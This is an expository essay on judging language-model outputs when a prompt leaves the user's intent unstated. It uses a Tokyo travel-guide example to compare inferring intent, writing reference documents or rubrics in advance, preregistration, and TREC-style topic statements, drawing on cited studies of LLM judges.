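# How to judge language-model outputs when the request leaves the intent unstated

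## Why an unstated intent leaves the judge without a standard

People rarely tell a language model everything they want from it. A prompt is underspecified when it leaves out something the quality of the answer depends on, such as the audience, purpose, scope or length. The model answers anyway, and often a judge then has to evaluate the answer. The judge may be a researcher ranking two models, a company choosing between two wordings of a prompt, or a second language model doing this work in bulk. Any judge needs a standard for what makes an answer good, and an underspecified prompt supplies only part of one.

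*Does Structured Intent Representation Generalize?* (Peng, 2026) gives the example of a person who asks a model to "write a 5-day Tokyo travel guide" with major attractions, budget information and transport tips. Peng also sets out everything this person wants as answers to eight questions, called "5W3H": what, why, who, when, where, how to do it, how much, and how it should feel. The prompt includes almost none of the details that follow. The guide is for first-time visitors to Japan, urban professionals aged 25 to 35, who will travel in spring. It should run to 1,200–1,500 words, include a cost table, cover at least five attractions, leave out venues that have closed, and suit a travel blog for beginners.

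Suppose the model could return either of two guides. One, at 1,350 words, covers Senso-ji, Meiji Shrine, Shibuya and a few cherry-blossom spots, explains how to use a prepaid transit card, and ends with a table of daily costs for one adult. The other, at 2,600 words, suits a family with two small children in August. It covers Ueno Zoo, an aquarium and Tokyo Tower, schedules indoor afternoons to avoid the heat, includes a budget for four people in each day's text, and gives tips on child fares and stations with lifts.

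Both guides cover five days and include the attractions, the budget and the transport tips. A judge who has only the prompt can check those things and catch plain errors, such as a wrong fare. But which guide is better depends on who the readers are and when they will travel. The judge might prefer the family guide for its detail or the shorter one for its brevity, and could defend either choice. Calling it a tie would be wrong for both audiences, because the blog's readers are plainly better off with the short guide and the parents with the long one. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, call judging under such conditions an "ill-posed" task and suspect that evaluators fall back on surface qualities like style.

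### Intent, prompt, output and what the judge knows

Four things are easy to confuse when judging an output. The intent is what the person wants the output to achieve, whether or not they write it down. The prompt is the text the person sends. The output is what the tested model returns. The judge's information is everything the judge sees besides the output, which may be the prompt alone or the prompt with a list of requirements, a sample answer, or context. Context means facts about the user or the purpose that the prompt omits and an evaluator supplies.

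The Tokyo example is unusually convenient because Peng made up both the prompt and the intent, so the intent is on record. Real intents can be vaguer. People leave things out to save time, as Malaviya and colleagues point out, but also because they are unsure what they need.

The tested model and the judge may be given different text. If an evaluator gives only the judge Peng's full description, the judge can mark an output down for lacking a cost table that the model's prompt never mentioned. An evaluator might instead compare the short prompt with a long one containing all eight answers, and show the judge each output with the prompt that produced it. The judge then has more information when scoring the long prompt's output. A higher score for that output may mean that the long prompt had better conveyance: it got the intent across to the tested model, and the output fits that intent more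 closely. It may also mean only that the judge had different grounds for scoring.

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, keep these apart in their study of deep research agents, systems that search the web over many steps and write long reports with citations. They take a complete query *q*, remove or blur some of its information to get a vaguer query *q′*, and average this difference over many queries:

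S(a(q′); q) − S(a(q); q)

Here a(·) is the agent's answer to a query, and S(a; q) is the score of answer a against the complete query *q*. Only the agent's prompt changes, and *q* is the standard for both answers.

### How a language-model judge scores

A judge can be a person or a language model. A language-model judge is an ordinary model that receives one or two outputs, an instruction to evaluate them, and anything else the evaluator includes. It returns a score or a choice, often with a short justification.

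An experiment that preceded the Tokyo one scored outputs one at a time. In *Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Peng (2026) had DeepSeek-V3 rate 540 outputs in separate calls, so no rating could influence the next. Each output got a whole number from 1 to 5 on task completion, structure, specificity, adherence to constraints, overall quality and "goal alignment". A 5 on goal alignment requires an exact match on audience, purpose, depth and format. A 3 is for an output that does the task but in the wrong direction, such as a literary essay for someone who needed a decision framework. Both Tokyo guides would probably score well on adherence to constraints, since the prompt sets so few, but the judge can't score their goal alignment without knowing the intended audience.

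In pairwise judging, the judge sees two outputs and picks one. Malaviya and colleagues also let their judges declare a tie, and asked them for a written reason. They used five language-model judges for each pair of tested models and never let a model judge its own output, since models tend to favour their own writing. Pairwise judging makes a missing standard easier to see than single scoring does, because two judges with different readers in mind will pick different guides. Single scoring can hide the problem, since both guides may get a 4.

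### Three ways to tell the judge what is wanted

An evaluator can give the judge more than the prompt in several forms. One is a reference answer, which is an example of an acceptable output. For the Tokyo guide, it would be a finished guide of about 1,300 words with a spring itinerary and a cost table, and the judge would compare other guides with it. But a finished guide contains many incidental choices. If it starts in Asakusa, the judge has to work out that starting in Shinjuku would be just as good.

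A rubric is a list of separately checkable criteria, often weighted. One for the Tokyo guide might look like this:

- describes at least five attractions that are currently open (3 points)
- explains basics that a first-time visitor would not know (3 points)
- gives advice that fits March to May (2 points)
- includes a cost table (1 point)
- runs to 1,200–1,500 words (1 point)

A rubric leaves out the incidental choices, but it also leaves out anything its writer forgot or could not write as a checkable item, so a dull guide could score ten out of ten.

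A reference document is a written description of the intent and its requirements for the judge to use, not a sample answer. Peng's eight answers would serve as one if an evaluator showed them to the judge. In the document, the evaluator can explain why the cost table matters and who will use it. This helps when an output does something nobody foresaw, such as giving the costs in a clear list. It also leaves more for the judge to decide, such as whether the list is acceptable.

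Evaluators also combine these forms. Wen and colleagues gave the judge a query-specific rubric for two of their three benchmarks, and a general rubric with a reference answer for the third.

### A term from diagnostic testing

The reference standard is whatever the judge treats as settling whether an output is good. The phrase comes from medicine, where researchers check a new test against an established way of diagnosing the disease. *STARD 2015*, a checklist for reporting such studies by Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), calls the test under evaluation the "index test" and defines the reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present. A gold standard is a reference standard without error. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) point out in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* that most conditions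 have no single error-free test, and some researchers rely on panels of experts instead. Calling something a reference standard therefore leaves open that it may be wrong. According to Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, that is why CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging, replaced "ground truth" with "reference standard" in 2024.

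The standard has to be independent of the thing under test, or agreement between the two proves little. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) describes two ways independence can fail. In diagnostic review bias, the person reading the reference test already knows the result of the index test, the test being evaluated, and a positive result may lead them to search harder for disease. In incorporation bias, the index test is part of the standard. The paper's example is a study of how well X-rays and CT scans detect malfunctioning brain shunts. The standard was the neurosurgeons' decision to operate, but the surgeons had looked at those scans before deciding, which makes the scans appear more accurate than they are. A judge can make the same mistake with the family guide by reading it, concluding that the person must have children, and then praising how well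 the guide fits.

Hiding the output from whoever sets the standard prevents this, but not errors that come from a shared source. Alkhattab and Bokhary examined 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 33 of them, the correct label was a human reading of the same image that the system received, and in one more, the label's origin could not be determined. When the image doesn't show a lesion, the human and the system both miss it, and these studies count the system's answer as correct. One commercial family of systems detected 92.3% of lesions when the standard was a reading of the same X-rays, and 47.9% when it was a three-dimensional scan read by specialists who had not seen the system's results. The two evaluations also differed in size, design and population, so the standard may account for only part of the gap. Similarly, a judge and a tested model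 that both read only the short Tokyo prompt may both picture the same typical tourist, so the judge's approval is weak evidence that the person got what they wanted.

Independence does not make a standard correct, though. A stranger could write a detailed reference document for the Tokyo guide without seeing any outputs and still be wrong about what the person wants. Judging the guide also differs from medical diagnosis in a way no procedure can remove. A tooth is either inflamed or not, but the person asking may have no view on the word count until a guide arrives.

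The term also applies when researchers test the judge itself. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, treated a language-model judge as the index test and three physicians, who did not know the judge's labels, as the reference standard. The judge had to flag medical answers that were unsafely overconfident. It flagged every answer that the physicians' majority considered unsafe (a sensitivity of 1.00), but cleared only 55% of those they considered safe (a specificity of 0.55). Such a check works because physicians can say what an unsafe answer is. A panel of travel writers couldn't do the same for the Tokyo guides without knowing who was travelling.

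### How often prompts leave the intent open

Malaviya and colleagues sampled 3,580 queries from five datasets that researchers use to compare language models. They developed categories by reading queries, then had GPT-4o give each query every label that applied.

| Kind of query | What it means | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | Allows several detailed answers | "Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs?" | 76.17% |
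| Subjective | The answer depends on opinion or values | "Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century?" | 18.69% |
| Incomplete | Lacks information essential to any answer | "What is the best team in the league?" | 18.27% |
| Ambiguous | Has more than one meaning | "What is a transformer?" | 1.87% |
| Closed-ended | Calls for one specific, short answer | "What is the capital of France?" | 27.46% |

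The shares add up to about 142% because the labels overlap. At least 3.6% of the queries must carry both the open-ended and the closed-ended label, which look like opposites, so the labelling is rough. The sample also relies heavily on one source, with 2,500 queries from Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on competing answers. The 76% figure overestimates how often a judge lacks a standard, since some open-ended questions have answers that would satisfy nearly anyone. In a stricter count from the same study, three language models all labelled 1,881 of the queries, or 53%, as needing more context.

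The low figure for ambiguity also matters because the Tokyo prompt is open-ended rather than ambiguous. It has no word with two meanings, and asking "did you mean this or that?" would not fix it. It is much like a request in the study's sample for a five-day Swiss itinerary starting in Basel, which leaves out facts such as the budget, preferred activities and travelling companions.

Wen and colleagues studied what people add to a query when the first answer disappoints them. In two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, they found 203 cases where the researcher rewrote the query after seeing an answer. In 176 of these, the final query contained information missing from the first. Of those 176, 45% added scope (a period, a place, a population), 37% added precise terminology and 33% added preferences about the answer, such as its format. The sample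 is small, and queries that were rewritten are likely to have lacked something, so the study is better evidence of what people omit than of how often they omit it. In the Tokyo case, the season would count as scope, and the word limit and cost table as preferences.

A judge can't rely on differences between outputs to reveal that a request left the intent unstated, because a model may make the same assumption each time. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports a test of this on short programming tasks with details removed. For between 50.3% and 73.0% of the underspecified tasks, depending on the model and benchmark version, all ten programs generated were indistinguishable in behavior. Travel guides vary more than short programs, so these figures don't carry over directly. Still, ten Tokyo guides could differ in every sentence and all assume the same reader, and a judge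 comparing them would see no sign that the person had left anything out.

The standard therefore has to come from somewhere else, and there are four main views on where. The first is that the judge should infer the most likely intent from the prompt and score the output against it. The second is that someone should write the standard down before anyone sees an output. The third is that the judge should consider several possible intents, such as the young first-time visitor's and the parents', and assess the output under each. The fourth is that only the person who asked can say whether the guide is good.

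## The view that the judge should infer the most likely intent

People rarely say everything they mean, and usually they don't need to. When someone answers an invitation with "I have a lot of work to do", the host understands that they have declined. *Implicature in Interaction* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) uses this example to introduce implicature, the philosopher Paul Grice's term for meaning that a speaker conveys without stating it. According to Grice, listeners assume the speaker is cooperating, so they look for a reading that makes the remark relevant.

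Requests to language models rely on the same habit. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a walking tour for the elderly. The user doesn't mention rest breaks or accessible routes, because any competent guide would know to include them. A model that plans the breaks unprompted is a better assistant than one that doesn't, but a judge who checks only the literal request can't tell them apart. So the judge should infer what the user most likely wanted, as a competent person would, and score the output against that. Nobody has to interview the user or write anything beforehand, so the method works on any prompt, including one from an old log whose author nobody can reach.

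### The wording of the goal-alignment rubric

Peng put this view into practice in the first 5W3H study. The judge's instructions define goal alignment as a match with "the USER'S ACTUAL INTENT, not just generic quality". When the prompt is detailed, the judge checks the output against what the prompt specifies. When it is short, the judge must "infer the MOST LIKELY user intent from context", and then choose a score:

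| Score | What it means |
|---|---|
| 5 | Audience, purpose, depth and format all match, and the user can use the output at once |
| 4 | The output achieves the main goals, with minor gaps in depth or specificity |
| 3 | The output completes the task but goes in the wrong direction |
| 2 | The output is generic, and the user needs at least three follow-up prompts |
| 1 | The output is irrelevant or misses the purpose completely |

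Most of these levels require the judge to make a claim about a user they know nothing about. To give a 2, for instance, the judge has to predict how many more prompts the user would send. According to Peng's paper, a business executive who asks about a topic probably wants analysis to act on, not a general overview. That sounds right, but the judge can apply it only after guessing that the user is an executive. One of the short business prompts reads, in full, "Analyze the competitive landscape of China's new energy vehicle market", which a student or a journalist could also have typed.

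The levels also leave room for interpretation. Peng's example of a 3 is a literary essay written in place of a decision framework, but when a tested model wrote one, the judge gave it a 2. The judge's instructions didn't include this example, which may explain the difference. Peng's follow-up study kept the measure and describes its standard as the user's "specified (or inferred) intent".

### How much a model can infer

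The view assumes that unstated requirements can be inferred. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, tested this with 60 requirements, 20 for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They took some requirements from existing prompts and had GPT-4o propose others, then kept those that at least one of three annotators considered important. Each prompt stated ten of a task's requirements and omitted the other ten, so they could compare how often models met the same requirement when it was stated and when it wasn't. Scripts checked some of the outputs and language-model judges checked the rest, agreeing with human checks 95.6% of the time on average.

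The models met an omitted requirement at least 98% of the time in 41.1% of cases. This share was highest for format requirements, such as opening with a summary, at 70.7%. It was 22.9% for requirements that apply only in some situations, such as warning travellers about the weather, which matters to someone planning a week in China in July.

These figures show that models often do what people would want without being told, but not that the models inferred what anyone wanted. A model that opens every answer with a summary will meet an unstated requirement for one whether or not it has inferred what the reader needs, and the experiment had no actual users whose needs it could have inferred. Yang and colleagues attribute the successes to how each model was trained.

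The results for model updates fit that explanation. Across successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3, accuracy fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the omitted requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, outputs became 48% less likely to be easy to skim. A language-model judge goes through updates too, so the requirements it infers from a short prompt may also change.

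Stating every requirement has a drawback, because models can become less reliable at meeting each one as the list grows. When a prompt contained a single requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 in the same prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama-3.3-70B. The drop was much larger for some requirements, such as using analogies and examples, where GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 81.3%. This supports inferring intent, because a person may get a better answer by leaving out what the model does anyway. All these models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones probably handle long lists better.

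If the judge is to infer a single most likely intent, readers should also broadly agree on what it is. Hota and Jokinen gave 51 people 30 short messages and asked whether each sender mainly wanted information, guidance or a response to a feeling. Agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.414 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). For the median message, 72% of people chose the most common reading, but for the most divisive one only 43% did. GPT-4o matched the most common reading on 26 of the 30 messages and GPT-3.5 on 10. A good model can therefore approximate the most common reading, as Peng's instruction asks, but most people read the most divisive message some other way. The messages were also written to fit three broad categories, and a travel guide's possible readers differ in many more ways.

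A model may also represent an intent internally and then fail to act on it. For *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) wrote 120 messages in which someone shares a thing they have made, such as a birdhouse. Each of the 60 objects appeared twice, once from a person who wanted recognition and once from a person who wanted criticism. Kwon trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell the two intents apart. The probe was right every time on all six models tested, from four families. In a harder version, the sender only implied the intent, for example by saying that the object was a birthday present for their mother or would go in a portfolio. The probe still got 87–95% right, against 65% for a classifier that used only the words.

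The replies were less consistent. When the sender had made clear that they wanted recognition, three of the models held back unrequested feedback 57–65% of the time, while the other three did so 82–93% of the time. Three people, including Kwon, read 60 replies from one of the models, and the automatic scoring agreed with their majority verdict on 88% of them. Telling that model to "consider what this person is looking for" lowered the rate at which it held back feedback from 65% to 45%. Telling it the intent outright raised the rate to 93%.

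Peng's instruction to infer the intent is about as vague as the one that backfired with Kwon's models. Those were small open models writing replies rather than scoring them, though, and a single independent researcher wrote the messages. The result is a good reason to test judges for the same failure, but it doesn't show that they have it.

Kwon's implied messages also contained a clue, because mentioning a birthday present or a portfolio suggests what the person wants. The Tokyo prompt contains no clue about children or the month of travel, so even a careful judge can only guess these from who usually asks for such guides.

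### When the judge and the tested model guess alike

Like the judge, the tested model defaults to the typical user. Peng considers a request for a Tokyo itinerary to have a "near-universal interpretation" of three to five days, popular attractions and practical tips. A model given no information about the traveller writes much the same thing. The parents travelling in August would get a guide meant for someone else, and the judge could still give it a 5.

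Research on questions with known answers shows how this can happen. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models (2025)*, each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. The effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own provider or family. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight (2025)* reports that judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84, and that some of this relationship remained after controlling for accuracy. Peng's judge, DeepSeek-V3, also scored its own outputs. It gave them an average of 4.93 for short prompts, compared with 4.15 and 3.95 for the other two models. Peng suspects self-preference, but shared assumptions about the user could produce the same pattern.

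Neither of the two studies of correlated judgment measured guesses about intent, so the size of the effect on such guesses is unknown. It would also be harder to detect. Researchers with an answer key can see when the judge and the model make the same mistake, but without a record of the user's intent, they can't tell a shared wrong guess from a correct one.

Adding judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. The usual formula for the number of independent judges that would give as much information is

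n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation. This matches the paper's figure. Choosing a different sort of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges (2026)* reports correlated errors between language models and another kind of automated judge, and the correlation persisted with each vendor's more advanced models. Unstated conventions and shared training are among the causes the paper considers, though its data can't separate them.

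A defender of inference could answer that defaults are often right. If most people who send the Tokyo prompt are ordinary first-time tourists, a judge who pictures one will usually be correct, and that may be enough for someone choosing a model for the general public. But inference was supposed to reward models for understanding users. When the judge and the model share a default, a model that gives everyone the same guide scores as well as one that recognized what the person needed.

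### Writing the inferred intent down first

Peng's judge receives the prompt and one output together, and returns a score with one or two sentences of reasoning. It doesn't have to state which reader it assumed. Because it scores each output separately, it infers the intent of the same short prompt three times, once for each model. It could infer a different reader from each Tokyo guide and give both guides a 5 for suiting those readers.

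To keep the outputs from influencing its inference, the judge can write down the intent it infers from the prompt alone, before it sees any output. This takes one more call per task, but the judge then holds every output to the same standard, and anyone can read what it assumed.

What this doesn't guarantee is a good guess. Zhang and colleagues tested a close equivalent on 1,147 pairs of outputs for which human preferences were known. The judge had to pick the preferred output in each pair. It did so without written criteria, then with criteria it had derived from the request, and then with criteria people had written. Results for four of the seven judges were as follows:

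| Judge | No criteria | Its own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Random guessing would score 50%. The pairs are deliberately hard, and the worse output is often longer or better formatted, so judges would do better on ordinary pairs. Writing criteria first helped all seven judges, but using human criteria added another 22 to 28 percentage points.

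The people who wrote those criteria also saw only the request, not the outputs. This supports half of the case for inference, that a competent reader can find requirements a request leaves unstated. The evidence is against the other half, that a language-model judge is such a reader. The best of five automatic methods recovered only 53.8% of the human criteria. Generating more criteria didn't close the gap, and a newer model doesn't seem to either. On the same test, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, report that GPT-5.4 scored 61.1% without written criteria and 60.3% with its own. They argue that models tend to write generic criteria, such as clarity and completeness, which both outputs in a pair can satisfy. If so, writing the intent down doesn't change the shared defaults.

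One request in the RubricBench study reads "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The human-written criteria require an answer to include a request for the missing interest rate. The model's criteria check the arithmetic, so it favoured an output that used an assumed rate of 3% over one that requested the rate. The model's criteria reflected an assumption that the person wanted a number straight away, and writing the criteria down didn't correct it. But someone reading the criteria could spot the mistake, which they couldn't do from a score alone.

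A judge can also disregard a standard available to it. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the human criteria required complete, reusable code. The judge noted that one output did not meet this requirement but still chose it because it explained the problem better.

Criteria chosen from the prompt alone can work much better than the ones judges write for themselves. Sun and colleagues built a bank of criteria from about 36,600 preference pairs, each consisting of a preferred and a rejected output. Their system selects six criteria for each new prompt before any output is scored. A judge using these criteria reached 82.8%, compared with 83.1% using human criteria. But because the selection depends only on the prompt's text, the judge would score the blogger's and the parents' guides against the same six criteria if they typed the same Tokyo request.

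## The view that the standard should be written before any output is seen

A judge can infer the intent behind the Tokyo prompt and write it down before reading any guides, but it is still a guess. In the second view, someone who knows what the person wants, or who can ask, writes a reference document instead and finalizes it before seeing any output. Every judge then uses that document.

The main argument for writing the standard first is that evaluators can otherwise adjust it to suit an output they like. For example, a judge who reads the family guide may conclude that the person who asked must have children. Evaluators may do this honestly, without noticing. If the standard already specifies young professionals travelling in spring, the judge has to mark the guide down or change the standard openly. Reading outputs can also change an evaluator's criteria for good reasons (this is called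 criteria drift), which is a large part of the argument for letting the person who asked set the standard.

Writing the standard first also makes comparisons between models fairer, because the judge doesn't have to infer the intent again for each output. The judge can still apply the standard unevenly.

Other people can also inspect a written standard. A travel editor might object that 1,500 words is too little for a five-day itinerary and a cost table. That objection is most useful before the test, when nobody knows which model it would help.

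A standard written in advance would give an evaluator all three benefits even if it misdescribed what the person wants. The view therefore depends as much on a good source of information about the person's intent as on writing the standard early.

### From the person's intent to a frozen document

The best person to write the standard is whoever made the request, or someone who interviews them. A developer of one of the tested systems is a bad choice, because they know what their system does well. The writer should also record where the intent comes from. The requester's answers are the strongest source, followed by things they wrote earlier, such as a brief for the travel blog. If the prompt comes from an old log and nobody can reach its author, the writer has to choose an intent and should label it as an assumption.

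The document starts with the purpose and the audience, followed by the requirements in order of importance. The writer then lists acceptable alternatives to keep the judge from treating one way of meeting a requirement as the only way. The writer also lists what the person has no view on, so that the judge doesn't fill those gaps with their own preferences.

A second person checks the draft standard, also without seeing any outputs from the test. They can't confirm that the requester wants a cost table without asking, but they can find contradictions and vague wording. To do this, both people can score a few practice outputs with the draft and compare results. Where they disagree, the wording probably needs work. The practice outputs should come from a model outside the test, or the draft may favour one of the models being tested.

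The writer then saves a final version with a date that someone else can confirm. The evaluator runs the tested models only after that, giving them the prompt but no part of the document. Whether it is fair to hold the models to requirements the prompt omitted is a separate dispute. The evaluator also has to keep the document off any website that a model with search tools could reach. The judge receives the same document with every output, and nothing that identifies which system wrote the output.

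If someone later finds a mistake in the written standard, the evaluator can write a second version, keep the first, and report the scores under both.

### A reference document for the Tokyo guide

Using Peng's eight answers as the source, a short document might read:

Version 1 of the standard for the request "write a 5-day Tokyo travel guide", with major attractions, budget information and transport tips, is based on the requester's written answers to eight questions, collected before any model received the prompt. A travel blog for beginners will publish the guide, and readers should be able to plan a first trip with it. They are urban professionals aged 25 to 35 who have never visited Japan and will travel in spring. The requirements, most important first, are a five-day plan that suits these readers and the season, at least five attractions, none of them closed, transport advice for people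 who don't know the system, a cost table, and a length of 1,200 to 1,500 words. A clear list of costs in one place can replace the table, and the days can cover the districts in any order. Judges should neither reward nor penalize coverage of hotels, restaurants or day trips outside the city, and should declare a tie if two guides meet the requirements equally well.

Under this document, the 1,350-word guide easily beats the family guide, which has the wrong audience, the wrong season and too many words. A guide that lists its costs clearly but has no table loses nothing, though it would lose a point under the rubric given earlier for the same request. A 1,700-word guide with good transport advice beats a 1,300-word guide without any, because transport ranks above length.

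The last few entries show how much a writer has to add even when the intent is on record. Peng's answers include the audience, the season and the word count, but the writer added the order of importance, the acceptable alternatives and the open matters. A careful writer would ask the requester about each addition.

The ranking and the rule for ties also guard against mistakes that Zhang and colleagues observed when language models applied criteria written by people. In one case, both outputs failed an essential requirement, and the judge simply counted how many of the five criteria each met. In another, both outputs met every criterion, so the judge chose between them using a consideration of its own.

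### Registering a standard and registering a study

In most sciences, researchers who preregister a study record their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect data. An evaluator comparing a short prompt for a Tokyo guide with a long one could register the prediction that the long prompt will score higher, the number of guides per prompt, the rule for excluding failed outputs and the statistical test. None of this defines what makes a guide good. Even if the evaluator registered the exact wording of an instruction to "infer the most likely intent", the judge could still assume a different reader each time.

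A comparison requires registering the analysis plan as well as the reference document. An evaluator who froze only the reference document could generate fifty guides from each prompt and report the ten that make the long prompt look best.

The evaluator also has to choose how public to make the standard. In a public registration, they post the full document on a site that records the date. Anyone can then read it and object, but the text may reach the tested models through web search or training data.

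An evaluator can use a cryptographic hash to prove that the standard was written before the test without revealing it early. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a string of 64 characters. Changing one comma gives a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same string. The evaluator publishes the string before the test and the document afterwards, and anyone can check that they match. If the document is short, the evaluator should add random characters to it before computing the hash, because otherwise an outsider could guess the text and confirm the guess.

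If an evaluator keeps the standard private and publishes only a hash of it, nobody can object to the standard before the results are in. The evaluator could also publish hashes of five different standards and later reveal only the one under which their model wins. They can rule this out by stating in advance how many documents they have committed to and then revealing all of them. Whether the evaluator publishes the standard itself or only a hash, the date shows only that the text existed by then. To show that the outputs came later, the evaluator needs dated records of the model runs, and even those can't rule out an earlier private trial.

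Preregistration is fairly new to research on language technology. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) traces it to papers by van Miltenburg and colleagues (2021) and Søgaard and colleagues (2023), which proposed and debated it. Zhu and Zhang write that studies have rarely used it.

Zhu and Zhang's own study is an exception. It tested whether a language model could tell from a partly finished solution if the final answer would be correct. Before starting, they set how consistent this judge had to be, and it fell short. Repeated rankings of the same candidates in the same time window had a correlation of 0.40, against a required 0.90. When they sent identical requests to a second version of the judge the next day, agreement was 0.78, against a required 0.99. The judge often gave the candidates almost identical scores, which makes rankings unusually unstable. Verdicts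 on two guides as different as the blogger's and the parents' should be steadier.

Still, fixing the standard in advance doesn't ensure that a judge will apply it consistently. Zhu and Zhang estimate that a pilot with about 2% of their calls would have exposed the problem, and they recommend measuring a judge's consistency before setting any threshold that depends on it.

Some guidance on reporting evaluations also covers preregistration. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) draws on 730 recommendations that two reviewers extracted from 52 papers on evaluating AI. The resulting framework lists "development and design preregistration" at the design stage, and one of the recommendations concerns whether the developer published a "verifiable preregistration".

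The public tool built on this framework covers 5,816 models, but it has no fields of its own for commitments made before a run. Ghosh and colleagues worried that evaluators would not adopt a tool with fields for things they don't normally publish, so they left such commitments to separate preregistration systems. The worry seems reasonable, since the median benchmark in their data had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. Readers of a score in the tool will usually have to look elsewhere to learn whether the standard came before the outputs.

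### Topic statements in information retrieval

Researchers who test search engines have written their standards down for decades. They take a fixed collection of documents and a set of queries, and assessors decide which documents are relevant to each query. A query alone is a poor basis for judgment, because two assessors may imagine different needs behind it. Since 1992, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) has therefore used topic statements, which normally have a title, a description and a narrative. The search engine receives the title. The description explains what the person has in mind, and the narrative often gives criteria for relevance.

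For the title "Tokyo rail passes", the description might be "Which passes save money on a five-day visit?" The narrative might add that a relevant document compares prices for adult visitors and that documents about commuter passes don't count. Together, the three parts are close to a reference document for a language model's output. The information is also divided in the same way, since the search engine gets only the title while the assessor reads all three parts.

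Many newer collections take their queries from search logs and have no descriptions or narratives, so language-model judges often see only the query. In *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments*, Keller, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps to have a language model write the missing descriptions and narratives. They took Bing queries from the 2019 and 2020 editions of a TREC track and had four open models judge the documents with different parts of the generated text.

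| What the judges saw | Agreement, 2019 | Agreement, 2020 | Judged relevant, 2019 | Judged relevant, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query only | 0.39 | 0.43 | 70.7% | 63.4% |
| Query and description | 0.42 | 0.46 | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| Query and narrative | 0.44 | 0.47 | 60.1% | 51.5% |
| All three | 0.43 | 0.49 | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| Human assessors' share | – | – | 44.3% | 31.7% |

Agreement among the four judges, measured by Fleiss' kappa, rose with every addition to the bare query. The judges also accepted fewer documents, though still far more than the human assessors had. Most of that drop came with the narrative, the part that can exclude documents.

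The statements also made the test collections slightly more reusable. Keller and colleagues removed the documents that only one research team's systems had found, ranked all the systems again, and compared the new ranking with the old. On the longest result lists, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.776 for 2019 and 0.910 for 2020 with the full statements, compared with 0.755 and 0.878 with the query alone.

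But judges can agree with one another and still be wrong about what the person wanted. Agreement with the human assessors, measured by Cohen's kappa, depended on what information the model had when it wrote the statement. The figures below are for the largest judge, gpt-oss-120b. Of the three collections, only the 2004 one has full topic statements written by people.

| What the judge used | 2019 | 2020 | 2004 |
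|---|---|---|---|
| The original TREC topic | 0.41 (query only) | 0.39 (query only) | 0.56 (full statement) |
| A statement generated from the query | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| The best statement generated from the query and judged documents | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

When the model had only the query, the statement it wrote brought the judge's judgments no closer to the assessors' in 2019 and hardly closer in 2020. Agreement clearly improved when the model also saw documents that people had already marked relevant or not relevant. Those documents carry information about what the assessors wanted, but a statement that depends on them is not written strictly in advance.

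The 2004 column is the best evidence for having a person write the standard. The judge reached 0.56 with the human statement and 0.31 with one that a model generated from the query. For the 49 topics new that year, the people who wrote the statements also judged the documents, so the statements came from people who knew what they were looking for.

In a further test, gpt-oss-120b generated replacements for missing parts of the human statements. The descriptions it generated from the title scored 0.67 for similarity in meaning to the originals, where 1 is a perfect match. Its narratives scored 0.55 and were more than twice as long as the originals. People use the narrative to give details that a reader can't work out from the query, so it makes sense that the model did worse there.

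### Rubrics that people wrote without seeing the answers

The human criteria in the RubricBench study had an advantage over the criteria that judges wrote for themselves, partly because of how people produced them. For each request, two of the nine experts independently drafted criteria from the request alone. A senior reviewer then merged the drafts, keeping what they agreed on and removing anything subjective, ambiguous or inessential. Each request had two to ten criteria, each written as a single yes-or-no question. The team then checked the rubrics for contradictions and overlaps and tried them on held-out model responses, so responses may have influenced some of the wording.

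Zhang and colleagues also ran a smaller test that separates the quality of the criteria from the skill of the judge. Two people and a Gemini model each judged 100 pairs of outputs, once with the human criteria and once with criteria Gemini had generated.

| Judge | Human criteria | Gemini's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

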